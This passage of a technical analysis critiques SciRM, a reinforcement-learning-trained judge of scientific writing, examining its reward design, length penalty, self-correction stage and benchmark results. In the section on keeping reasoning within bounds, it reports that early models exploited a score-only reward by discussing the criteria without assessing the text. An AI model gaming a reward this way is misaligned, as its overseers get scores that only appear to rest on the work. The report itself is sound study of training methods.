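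"Right" means agreement with the gold score, whoever assigned it. Şahinuç and colleagues' item counts imply that GPT-4o supplied about 86% of the training labels for actionability. SciRM generates its own reasoning, but GRPO will still reinforce whatever reasoning leads to GPT-4o's scores, including scores that are too low.

### A near miss earns no more than a far one

On a five-point scale, all wrong scores receive the same reward. If the gold score is 1, a predicted score of 2 or 5 receives 0.5.

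This affects which score a judge should give when it is unsure. Suppose that, from what the judge can tell, a comment's gold score has a 40% chance of being 1, a 30% chance of being 3 and a 30% chance of being 4. The expected reward for a score is 0.5 plus the chance that it is exactly right, so the judge does best by answering 1. But a 1 would be off by 1.5 points on average and a 3 by only 1.1, so a teacher who had to give a single grade would probably prefer the 3.

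This kind of reward trains a judge to give the most likely score. That maximises accuracy, but it may be the wrong policy for quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large errors heavily, or for ranking comments from worst to best. Şahinuç and colleagues report accuracy and F1, neither of which would show whether a judge made fewer but larger mistakes. A reward that fell with distance from the gold score would be easy to write, but it would suit the actionability scale poorly because the steps are not equally large. Moving from 3 to 4, for example, replaces a stated but vague action with an implied but concrete one.

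### Keeping the reasoning within bounds

The team added a length penalty because of two problems in early training runs. Some models exploited the reward by writing responses that discussed only the scoring criteria. The program checks only the score, so a model that still guesses well loses no reward by neglecting the text it is supposed to assess. Training was also sometimes unstable, with models generating text until they hit the maximum length.

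The penalty depends on the number of tokens in the output, $L$, the maximum allowed, $T$, and a setting $k$ between 0 and 0.5 that fixes how wide the penalised zones are:

$$f(L,T) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(kT-L)^2}{kT^2} & \text{if } L < kT \\[2ex] \dfrac{(L-(1-k)T)^2}{(T-(1-k)T)^2} & \text{if } L > (1-k)T \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The final reward is the score reward minus $f$. With a maximum of 2,000 tokens and $k = 0.2$, chosen only for illustration, outputs of 400 to 1,600 tokens incur no penalty. An output of 1,800 tokens is 200 over the upper limit and loses $(200/400)^2 = 0.25$, so a correct score at that length earns 1.25 instead of 1.5. At 2,000 tokens the penalty reaches 1, so a correct score earns 0.5, the same as a wrong score in an output with no length penalty. An output that reaches the maximum without giving a score gets −1.5.

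The formula's two denominators don't match. The upper one simplifies to $(kT)^2$, but the lower one is $kT^2$, where only $T$ is squared. A 200-token output, 200 below the lower limit, therefore loses only 0.05, and an empty output loses at most $k$, or 0.2. With $(kT)^2$ in both places, the 200-token output would lose 0.25, the same as an 1,800-token one. The missing brackets may be a misprint. If the team trained with the formula as written, it penalised short outputs much less than long ones.

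A small penalty can still have a large effect, because GRPO compares outputs only within their group. Suppose all four outputs give the correct score, but one runs to 1,640 tokens and loses 0.01. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.49. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives the long output an advantage of −1.73, three times the size of the negative advantage each wrong score received in the earlier example. If all four scores are wrong and only some outputs are too long, training makes the others more likely despite their wrong scores. On very easy and very hard items, the model can therefore end up learning only about length.

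A length penalty also can't measure whether the extra words add anything. In three of the four reasoning samples that Şahinuç and colleagues print from their trained models, the model gives its score and then writes another two or three sentences. In the example about short outputs, SciRM concludes that the score should be 1, then repeats that the comment gives no clear direction and adds advice on improving it. The two untrained or differently trained judges printed alongside stop after giving a score. A model that has learned to stay above a minimum length would be expected to pad its reasoning like this, but four examples are too few to establish the cause.

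### Stage two: grading with a draft in hand

In the second stage, the model first grades the training items as before. The researchers then remove the score, keep the reasoning, and append a reflection prompt with instructions to revisit the query and the criteria before giving a final score. The reward depends on both the first score and the final one.

| First score | Final score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
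| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

A model gets the largest reward for correcting a mistake and the largest penalty for abandoning a right answer. A reward based only on the final score would treat a model that corrected its own error the same as one that was right from the start.

Removing the score from the draft probably doesn't hide it from the model. The graded examples in the prompt tend to end their reasoning with a sentence that gives the score, and all the printed outputs from SciRM and SciRM-Ref include it somewhere in their reasoning. Unless the researchers also cut those sentences, the model can see its first score and only has to decide whether to keep it. A language model that has just read an argument for a 3 is likely to give a 3 again, so it may find it harder to judge independently than if it started fresh.

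Once trained this way, SciRM-Ref appears to judge without a separate draft or reflection, since the printed examples show only one block of reasoning and a score. Any benefit from practising revision must therefore show up in its first judgement. That could happen if the model learned to check the rubric as it writes. In one example, SciRM-Ref gives a score of 0, restates the rubric's requirements and gives 0 again, which may be a trace of the second stage or just more padding.

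### Why the bonus for self-correction probably cancels out

The four rewards look as though they favour correction over consistency. Whether they do depends on what GRPO compares. Let $c_1$ be 1 if the first score was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let $c_2$ be the same for the final score. The whole table then fits into one line:

$$r_p = 1.5\,c_2 - 0.5\,c_1 - 0.5$$

A correct final score gets a reward 1.5 higher than a wrong one, whether or not the first score was correct. After a wrong first score, the reward is 1.0 for a correct final score and −0.5 for a wrong one. After a correct first score, the rewards are 0.5 and −1.0.

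Now suppose that all four samples in a group start from the same draft. They then share the same first score, so $c_1$ is a constant within the group, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If a share $p$ of the final scores is right, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

and the first score appears in neither. For groups of four, the numbers are as follows.

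| Right final scores | Rewards after a wrong first score | Rewards after a right first score | Advantage of a right final score | Advantage of a wrong final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −1, −1, −1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 1, 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 1, 1, 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

Under this assumption, the elaborate reward has the same effect on training as a reward of 1 for a right final score and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus for correcting a mistake and the extra penalty for changing a right score to a wrong one make no difference.

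The order of steps in Şahinuç and colleagues' method suggests that all samples in a group share one draft, though they do not say so outright. The model first grades the items, the researchers build new prompts from its reasoning, and GRPO then samples several outputs from each prompt. The derivation would fail if the training program wrote a new draft for every sample and compared the results across drafts. If each of the four rows of the reward table occurred once in such a group, the mean reward would be 0, and the advantages would be 1.26 for correcting a mistake, 0.63 for staying right, −0.63 for staying wrong and −1.26 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A correction would then count for twice as much as consistency, as the researchers intended.

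It could also teach the model to give a wrong first score and then correct it, because doing so would raise the reward from 0.5 to 1.0. This could happen if training adjusted the draft's tokens as well as the final answer's. A shared draft supplied with the prompt prevents this, because training never rewards the model for writing it.

Even if the bonus cancels, the second stage still gives the model practice at scoring with a possibly mistaken argument in front of it, which stage one never did. Rare outcomes also get large advantages, which partly replaces the bonus. When the draft is wrong, most final scores will probably repeat its mistake, and a single correction gets an advantage of 1.73. When the draft is right, most final scores will probably stay right, and a single score that becomes wrong gets −1.73. Training therefore strongly affects both behaviours that the researchers wanted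 to single out whenever they are rare, regardless of the values in the reward table, though the effect fades as corrections become common.

To put more weight on self-correction while keeping a shared draft, a team would have to make the reward gap between right and wrong final scores wider when the first score was wrong than when it was right. It would also have to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which would cancel that change too. Including more wrong drafts in the training data is simpler.

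The stage-two reward also has no separate level for an output without a readable score, which presumably counts as wrong. Stage one gave such an output a full point less than a wrong score in the proper format. Unless stage two checks format in some other way, it gives both the same reward. This may be why SciRM's output format is more stable than SciRM-Ref's, a difference that *SciRM 7B* mentions without explaining.

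### Earlier training for self-correction

The idea of rewarding a model for improving on its first attempt comes from work on maths and coding problems. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers a problem, receives an instruction to look for errors, and answers again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers tends to produce a model that gives its best answer first and then hardly changes it. SCoRe's first stage therefore trains the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. Its second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. The developer BY571, in *SCoRe*, an open implementation for small models, writes the bonus as

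$$\alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two attempts, $r$ is the reward for each and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

SciRM-Ref's reward has the same form. If a right score is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then the reward for the second attempt plus a bonus with $\alpha = 0.5$ is $c_2 + 0.5\,(c_2 - c_1)$. Subtracting 0.5 gives the four values in the table. The important difference is that in SCoRe the model writes both attempts during training, so $r(y_1)$ varies between runs at the same problem and the bonus can favour some runs over others. In SciRM-Ref, if the draft is part of the prompt, the first attempt is the same in every run, so the bonus doesn't change which runs score higher.

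*ReflectRM* (Qin et al., 2026) uses reflection to choose between judgements rather than to revise one. The judge generates several analyses comparing two responses, then reflects on them to identify the most reliable and uses its verdict. On Qwen3-4B this raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points across four benchmarks. Choosing among analyses avoids the problem of a model favouring its own draft, but it can only help when at least one of the analyses is right. It also adds computation every time the judge is used, whereas the extra work for SciRM-Ref's reflection is done during training.

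### Whether to imitate first

SciRM learns without imitating a stronger model's reasoning, as do some other reasoning judges. In *RM-R1* (2026), however, Chen, Li and colleagues first fine-tune a chat model on reasoning traces from stronger proprietary models, then apply GRPO with a reward for picking the response that people preferred. They start with imitation because a small chat model exploring by itself tends to reason superficially, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces occasionally. They skipped this extra distillation for starting models that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1.

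Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues go straight to reinforcement learning in *J1* (2026). They give their main judge each pair of responses in both orders and grant the consistency reward only if it picks the better response both times, which discourages it from favouring whichever comes first. They also train a pointwise version without gold scores. It scores the two responses separately and is rewarded when the better one gets the higher score. This needs much cheaper data than SciRM, but it teaches only the order of the scores, so a judge could score every text two points too high without losing any reward.

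*JudgeLRM* (2025), by Chen, Hu and colleagues, also uses reinforcement learning without a distillation stage. The judge scores two responses and is rewarded for following the output format, ranking the responses correctly and coming close to the reference scores. Of these methods, only JudgeLRM gives inexact scores more credit when they are closer to the reference.

SciRM probably doesn't need distillation because its prompt serves part of the same purpose. Every input contains graded examples with written reasoning, which show the model how to reason from the criteria to a score, and the low rewards for malformed outputs teach it the format. These examples make the prompt long for every text the model grades. The method also depends on the chat model sometimes being right before training. If all four samples are nearly always wrong on a rubric, GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce, and a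 few traces from a stronger model would help more than further sampling.

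## What did the two stages change, on trained tasks and on new ones?

Şahinuç and colleagues tested the model after the first stage of GRPO (SciRM) and after both stages (SciRM-Ref) on four tasks. It was trained on two of them, grading related-work sections and grading review comments, but not on the other two, comparing novelty assessments and judging revised paragraphs. The figures are accuracies, and the average gives each task equal weight.

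| Model | Review comments | Related work | Revision (new) | Novelty (new) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| SciRM | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| SciRM-Ref | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
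| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The last four models were not trained on these tasks. Qwen3-8B is a general open model from 2025, and Skywork-Critic is a much larger open judge. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5.2 are versions from January and December 2025, and newer models have since surpassed both.

SciRM-Ref has the highest average in the whole comparison. Şahinuç and colleagues conclude that their training teaches skills that carry over to new tasks, and that the second stage strengthens reasoning. They say a single trained evaluator can therefore serve many tasks without retraining, and on their project page they describe its performance as close to that of closed models. The results are good evidence for the first stage but very little evidence for the second, whose only gain comes from 76 pairs of texts.

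Every model graded each test item five times, except the two OpenAI models, which did so three times. The models' output was random enough that scores could differ between attempts. The published spreads measure only that variation, so they don't show how much the results would change if the team trained a model again from the same starting point, which matters when two versions differ by a few points. The sample code in *SciRM 7B* keeps the same randomness setting, so a user who grades a comment twice may get different scores.

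### Most of the review labels came from GPT-4o

The team set aside 6,645 items, separate from the 58,712 training items, for testing on the two trained tasks. Of the test items, 4,788 are review comments and the rest come from related-work sections.

Judging by the counts of human labels on Hugging Face, GPT-4o wrote about 87% of all the review labels. The team probably reused the test comments that Sadallah and colleagues had set aside, in which case the test contains no human labels. If the team instead drew its test items at random from the merged data, GPT-4o wrote about 87% of the test labels too.

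A problem with the human labels is that the three annotators gave some comments three different scores. These comments have no majority score, so their gold labels must come from some other rule.

GPT-4o gave 5s much less often than human annotators did. When at least two of Sadallah and colleagues' three annotators agreed on an actionability score, that score was a 5 for 61% of comments. GPT-4o gave a 5 to only 20% of the comments it scored. For grounding, the shares were 72% and 37%, and for helpfulness, 46% and 8%. The two sets contain different comments from a different mix of conferences, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

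A smaller comparison on identical comments is consistent with this. Sadallah and colleagues' best small judge, trained only on GPT-4o's labels, gave 95 comments from human reviews an average of 2.34 for actionability, while the paper's first author gave them an average of 3.15. The first author also scored them higher on the other three aspects.

A model trained on GPT-4o's scores has an advantage when it is also tested against GPT-4o's scores. For example, fine-tuning raised the average kappa of Sadallah and colleagues' Llama model by 0.48 against GPT-4o's labels, but by only 0.21 against human annotators' labels. The smaller gain is still substantial, since the annotators' average agreement with one another was only 0.51.

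SciRM's comparison with stronger models is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 might follow the rubric's instruction to treat a clarification question as an explicit statement if it gives the authors something to do, while GPT-4o marks the question down as vague. GPT-5.2 would then lose a point for applying the rubric correctly. Şahinuç and colleagues report no separate results for the human-labelled comments, so their study doesn't show how much of SciRM's lead over GPT-5.2 on review comments comes from better grading.

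### Large gains on the trained tasks, all from the first stage

The next table breaks down the review task by aspect, with the majority-class baseline in the second column. The baseline for claims comes from the test set, and the others are estimated from all 10,000 comments that GPT-4o labelled.

| Aspect | Always the commonest label | Qwen2.5-7B | SciRM | SciRM-Ref | o3-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
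| Does the comment make a claim? | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Verifiability | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Actionability | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Grounding | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| All review items | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B did no better on the five-point scales than a program that ignores the comment. Five of the nine open models in the comparison, including two built as evaluators, scored below 0.48 overall. These low scores are partly due to the labels, which come from GPT-4o. The most common label on every five-point aspect is 3, so a model that gives 5s as often as people do will score badly.

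SciRM scores well above the baseline on every aspect. It gained about 30 points on both actionability and grounding, so the first stage taught the model to reproduce these labels.

The second stage rewarded the model for reconsidering its scores, but accuracy didn't improve on any of the five aspects, even on the comments it was trained on. Accuracy on actionability fell from 0.62 to 0.58, or about 40 more wrong scores per 1,000 comments, which is several times the variation between repeated attempts. F1 fell further, from 0.59 to 0.53, which suggests that SciRM-Ref also became worse at using the less common scores. Şahinuç and colleagues don't explain the drop.

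On related work the two versions are nearly identical.

| Aspect | Test items | Qwen2.5-7B | SciRM | SciRM-Ref | Qwen3-8B | o3-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the citation fit the cited paper? | 1,048 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Does the section position the paper as asked? | 204 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Does each paragraph keep to that positioning? | 605 | 0.94 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

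The second aspect is whether a related-work section states its paper's contribution where the prompt requires it, either in every paragraph or only at the end. Judging this means checking the whole section against a structural rule. The reasoning models hardly ever get it wrong, while SciRM gets about one in seven wrong.

Şahinuç and colleagues write that their models outperform all baselines when every item counts equally, but SciRM and GPT-5.2 both score 0.83. Equal weighting helps SciRM because more than half of the items are citation checks, on which it does as well as GPT-5.2 and much better than o3-mini. If each aspect counted equally, GPT-5.2 would lead with 0.89, followed by o3-mini with 0.87 and SciRM with 0.86.

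### Grading by criteria left out of training

To test new aspects, Şahinuç and colleagues trained another version, SciRM-Masked, without the actionability and grounding items. They plot its scores without printing the numbers. By their description, its actionability score fell between 0.49, for the best baseline (o3-mini), and 0.58, for the weaker of the fully trained models. On grounding, it scored below Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.2 and o3-mini but above the rest.

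| Aspect | Qwen2.5-7B | Trained without this aspect | SciRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.32 | between 0.49 and 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Grounding | 0.40 | between 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training on the other aspects therefore raised accuracy by at least 17 points on actionability and at least 8 on grounding, compared with about 30 for training on all aspects. This is the study's best evidence that a small grader can apply some of what it learns from one set of criteria to another.

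Şahinuç and colleagues believe that the model learned the underlying structure of the task. It could also have learned how GPT-4o grades review comments. Sadallah and colleagues found that GPT-4o underrated helpfulness in much the same way as it underrated actionability and grounding. SciRM-Masked's training data included helpfulness but not the other two aspects. If the model learned to grade helpfulness as harshly as GPT-4o does, it would also grade actionability and grounding harshly and match more of their labels, whether or not it applied their criteria closely.

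Two checks would help separate the explanations. One is to evaluate SciRM-Masked on the human labels alone, where GPT-4o's severity would hurt its results. The other is to have it grade each comment for helpfulness and compare that grade with the actionability label. If the helpfulness grade matched the label nearly as well as its actionability grade does, the new criteria would be contributing little.

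### Judging revised paragraphs

The revision task comes from Jourdan and colleagues, who had people assess machine-written revisions of paragraphs from scientific papers. A grader sees the original paragraph, an instruction (for example, to shorten it) and the revision, and answers two yes-or-no questions. Each question has 3,092 items, so sampling error is below one percentage point.

| Model | Follows the instruction | Better than the original | Both |
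|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SciRM | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| SciRM-Ref | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Selene Mini | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

SciRM's 5-point gain over its starting model is real transfer, because the texts and questions are both new and learning how GPT-4o grades review comments is of little use here. Most of the improvement is in judging whether the revision is better, which is also the harder question for every model in the table. In one printed example, the instruction is to remove inessential ideas, and the revision deletes a sentence that restates a definition. SciRM-Ref identifies the deletion and accepts the revision. DeepSeek-GRM, a 16-billion-parameter reward model, rejects it on the grounds that nothing inessential was removed.

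The second stage again made no difference. Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as SciRM and had no training for scientific writing, did better on both questions. Someone grading revisions would have gained more by switching to the newer model than by training the older one. We also can't tell how far any of these models is above the majority-class baseline without the share of positive labels for each question.

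### Do two novelty assessments agree?

SciRM-Ref clearly outscores SciRM only on the novelty task, 0.74 to 0.61. Şahinuç and colleagues treat this as their main evidence for the second stage, because the task requires a model to work out the verdict implied by each of two texts and then compare the verdicts.

The texts come from *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), in which Afzal, Nakov and colleagues study machine-written feedback on the novelty of papers. One text in each pair is a standard paragraph that a language model wrote from a human reviewer's remarks, with instructions to keep the reviewer's judgement. The other is a short summary of a machine's assessment. People had labelled the human assessments "novel" or "not novel". The machine assessments had no labels, so Şahinuç and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to infer them. If the two labels match, the correct answer is "same".

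These inferred verdicts can be debatable. In one pair about a model that generates molecules, the reviewer called the paper a combination of known methods with limited novelty. The machine's assessment was that the paper is the first to combine two techniques in a particular way, but that its advances are "meaningful but largely incremental". The gold label is "different", so GPT-5.1 must have read the second assessment as "novel". The criteria partly support that reading, since a paper can count as novel without being groundbreaking, but "totally incremental" work counts as not novel. If GPT-5.1 misreads an assessment, the pair gets the wrong gold label.

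SciRM-Ref's accuracy of 0.74 is no better than the majority-class baseline, since always answering "same" is right for 56 of the 76 pairs. Qwen2.5-7B's 0.71 before training corresponds to 54 correct pairs, so the two stages together gained two pairs. The standard error for a score of 0.74 on a sample of this size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{76}} \approx 0.05$$

which means that another 76 pairs of the same kind could easily give a score anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84. The true uncertainty may be greater. In the two graded examples that the models receive, the same machine assessment appears with two different reviewers' assessments. If the test pairs overlap in this way, they cover fewer than 76 papers and provide less independent evidence.

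Repeating the grading five times doesn't reduce this problem, because it averages out the model's randomness but not the luck of which papers are in the set.

The scores of SciRM and SciRM-Ref differ by about ten pairs. Because both models graded the same pairs, a gap that size is less likely to be due to chance alone, so the second stage probably did change the model's behaviour, but it may not have improved its reasoning. Accuracy on this set depends heavily on how readily a model answers "same", since always answering "different" would score only 0.26. Skywork-Critic, which did well on revisions, scored 0.42 here, and DeepSeek-GRM scored 0.35. Both must have answered "different" for many pairs that matched.

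### What the F1 scores add

Şahinuç and colleagues also report F1, which can show whether a model recognises both kinds of pair, but they don't say whether or how they averaged it over the two answers. The figure could be F1 for one answer only, the plain mean of the two F1 scores, or a mean weighted by how often each answer is correct.

The claim-detection results show that the team must have used the weighted mean F1. About 788 of the 1,000 test comments make a claim, and SciRM's accuracy of 0.92 means it made about 80 errors. Whichever comments it got wrong, F1 for "claim" would be about 0.95, the plain mean would be at most 0.90, and the weighted mean would be 0.91 or 0.92. The published figure is 0.92.

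For the novelty pairs, the weighted mean is

$$F_1 = \frac{56}{76}\,F_{\text{same}} + \frac{20}{76}\,F_{\text{different}}$$

A program that always answers "same" gets an F1 of 0.85 for "same" and 0 for "different", for a weighted mean of 0.63. SciRM-Ref scores 0.70, so it labels some of the differing pairs correctly. We can estimate roughly how many from its accuracy and F1 together. A model that is right on 51 of the matching pairs and 5 of the differing ones has an accuracy of 56/76, or 0.74. Its F1 is 0.84 for "same" and 0.33 for "different", and the weighted mean is 0.70. Both the accuracy and the weighted mean match SciRM-Ref's. The last two columns below give approximate results of the same calculation for each model.

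| Grader | Accuracy | F1 | Matching pairs recognised, of 56 | Differing pairs recognised, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "same" | 0.74 | 0.63 | 56 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 48 | 6 |
| SciRM | 0.61 | 0.63 | at most 39 | at least 7 |
| SciRM-Ref | 0.74 | 0.70 | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 46 | 10 |
| o3-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 47 | 12 |

SciRM-Ref seems to label about 66 of the 76 pairs "same". It correctly labels 91% of the matching pairs and 25% of the differing ones, compared with 86% and 30% for the untrained model. The two percentages average 58% for each model. A program that gives every pair the same answer would average 50%. GPT-5.2 has the same accuracy as SciRM-Ref but correctly labels about twice as many differing pairs.

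On these estimates, the first stage made Qwen2.5 report disagreement where there was none, and the second stage made it answer "same" more often again. SciRM-Ref could have reached its higher accuracy without getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

Şahinuç and colleagues offer a different account, based on reading the models' reasoning. They say that without the second stage, a model may focus on a description such as "incremental" and overlook explicit statements that the work is new. In their example, the pair about generating molecules, SciRM answers "same" because both assessments call the advances limited. SciRM-Ref correctly answers "different" because only the second assessment leans towards "novel". SciRM-Ref's reasoning is better in that case, but the overall figures suggest that most of SciRM's errors were wrongly answering "different", and that SciRM-Ref's main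 error is wrongly answering "same". The example therefore does little to explain the ten extra correct pairs.

### Grading without written reasoning

The team also tested how much the models depend on writing out their reasoning. They removed the instruction to reason from the prompt, cut the reasoning from the graded examples, and had the models give only a score.

| Task | SciRM-Ref with reasoning | Change without it | Result without it |
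|---|---|---|---|
| Related work | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.81 |
| Review comments | 0.69 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Novelty | 0.74 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| Revision | 0.78 | −0.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.76 | −0.08 | 0.68 |

Without reasoning, the model's score dropped sharply on novelty but by only one point on revision, the other new task. Şahinuç and colleagues see the novelty drop as further evidence that reasoning allows the model to generalise to new tasks, but the revision result doesn't fit this explanation well. Neither does the average, since novelty alone accounts for three-quarters of the total loss. The model's score of 0.49 on the novelty pairs is also far below the 0.74 it would get by always answering "same", so without reasoning it must have answered "different" much more often. That could be another shift in how readily it gives each answer.

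The ablation removes the reasoning from the graded examples, so the model has less guidance on how the criteria apply to particular texts, as well as less room to reason. The model also had to answer in a format that its training never used. Testing the untrained Qwen2.5 the same way would have shown how much of the drop was related to SciRM's training, but the team ran the ablation only on its own models.

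Removing the reasoning lowers scores only slightly on the other tasks. On review comments, SciRM-Ref scores 0.64 without reasoning, well above the 0.49 that Qwen2.5 scored with it, so most of what SciRM-Ref learned about grading comments doesn't depend on writing out its reasoning. A user with many comments to grade could skip the reasoning and lose about five points, but reviewers would then get a score with no explanation.

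### How much rests on the average

SciRM-Ref averages 0.76 across trained and untrained tasks, compared with 0.75 for o3-mini. Its lead comes from related work and especially from review comments, where it is 9 points ahead. The review comment labels were mostly written by the same model whose scores SciRM-Ref learned from. The averages look different on the two new tasks alone.

| Model | Average of the two new tasks |
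|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 0.72 |
| SciRM | 0.695 |
| SciRM-Ref | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.695 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.77 |
| o3-mini | 0.81 |

On this average, SciRM now scores below its own starting model, and SciRM-Ref scores 5 points below o3-mini. But the average gives 76 novelty pairs the same weight as 6,184 revision judgements. If every item counted equally, both trained versions would score 0.78, the untrained model 0.73 and Qwen3-8B 0.81. All of the gain on new tasks would then come from the first stage.

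To show that the second stage helps, the team would need a larger novelty set with balanced answers and human verdicts on both assessments. They would also need to compare SciRM-Ref with a model given an equal amount of extra first-stage training, because SciRM-Ref was trained for longer than SciRM as well as differently. SciRM's novelty score fell from 0.71 to 0.61, and most of the later gain only made up for that fall. Repeating both runs a few times would show whether the fall was due to the method or to chance in one run.

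The starting model matters too. Şahinuç and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-7B after preliminary experiments, but in their published results the untrained Qwen3-8B beats it on every task except novelty. They don't report how either stage would affect Qwen3. In R3, models that could already reason at length gained much less from training than Qwen2.5 did, so SciRM's gains may not fully carry over to a newer model.

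## Do trained judges keep their accuracy when questions, writers or criteria change?

When SciRM was tested on new tasks, both the texts and the criteria changed. Other researchers have changed fewer things at once, such as the writer and the question.

### Newer models and new questions

Developers release new language models every few months, so a judge trained on one generation's answers soon has to assess the next generation's. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this with nine open models. The four weak models, which were older, solved 17–26% of a set of Olympiad-style maths problems, while the five strong models, which were newer or larger, solved 42–50%. The team trained some judges on the weak models' answers and others on the strong models' answers to the same questions.

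Each item contains a question and two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The judge compares the pair in both orders and scores a point only if it picks the right answer both times. A judge that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on 70,000 pairs from the maths set, using judgements that GPT-4o had written. They compared three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the judgements that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also uses the wrong ones. For an item $x$ with a right judgement $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$, it minimises

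$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\beta$ (here 0.1) sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the right judgement gains probability relative to the wrong one. The third recipe adds the two losses together.

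Averaged over the three models and three recipes, the judges got these percentages right on maths questions that were not in their training data.

| Judge's training | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 31.6 |
| On weak models' answers | 54.5 | 50.9 |
| On strong models' answers | 53.4 | 55.0 |

Singh and colleagues define four measures, each the difference between two of these accuracies.

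| Measure | What it compares | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Weak-trained judge: strong answers minus weak answers | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Strong answers: strong-trained judge minus weak-trained judge | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| BackCompatibility | Weak answers: strong-trained judge minus weak-trained judge | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| CompatibilityShift | Strong-trained judge: weak answers minus strong answers | −1.6 | −3.4 to +1.9 |

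Training on weak answers raised the judges' accuracy by about 19 points on both weak and strong answers, so what they learned carried over almost completely to the stronger models. FutureProof was negative for all nine judges, and Singh and colleagues conclude that trained judges struggle with newer models' answers. But the untrained models also did 3.5 points worse on strong answers than on weak ones, which suggests that the strong answers are harder to judge.

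Fresh training data still helps. Judges trained on strong answers did better on strong answers and lost little on weak ones, so they can replace the older judges. Supervised fine-tuning gained at most 2 points from the newer data, while the two training recipes that used DPO gained 4 to 7.6 points.

A cheaper option is to take the judge trained on weak answers and continue training it on strong ones. Singh and colleagues report that doing this with DPO improves future-proofing, but Ministral-8B's gap between weak and strong answers shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4 because its accuracy on weak answers fell, while its accuracy on strong answers stayed at about 55%. All three updated judges scored about 4 points lower on strong answers than judges trained on strong answers from scratch. The updated judges made only one pass through the new data, compared with three for the judges trained from scratch,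 so longer training might close some of that 4-point gap.

Changing the question hurt performance more. The team tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training data and on answers to questions it had never seen. The judges did worse on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons on the maths set and in all 12 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, where the gap was smaller. The averages for the maths set are below.

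| Recipe | Questions from training (%) | New questions (%) | Share of the training gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.7 | 33.4 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.0 | 45.5 | 85% |
| DPO | 61.5 | 55.7 | 80% |
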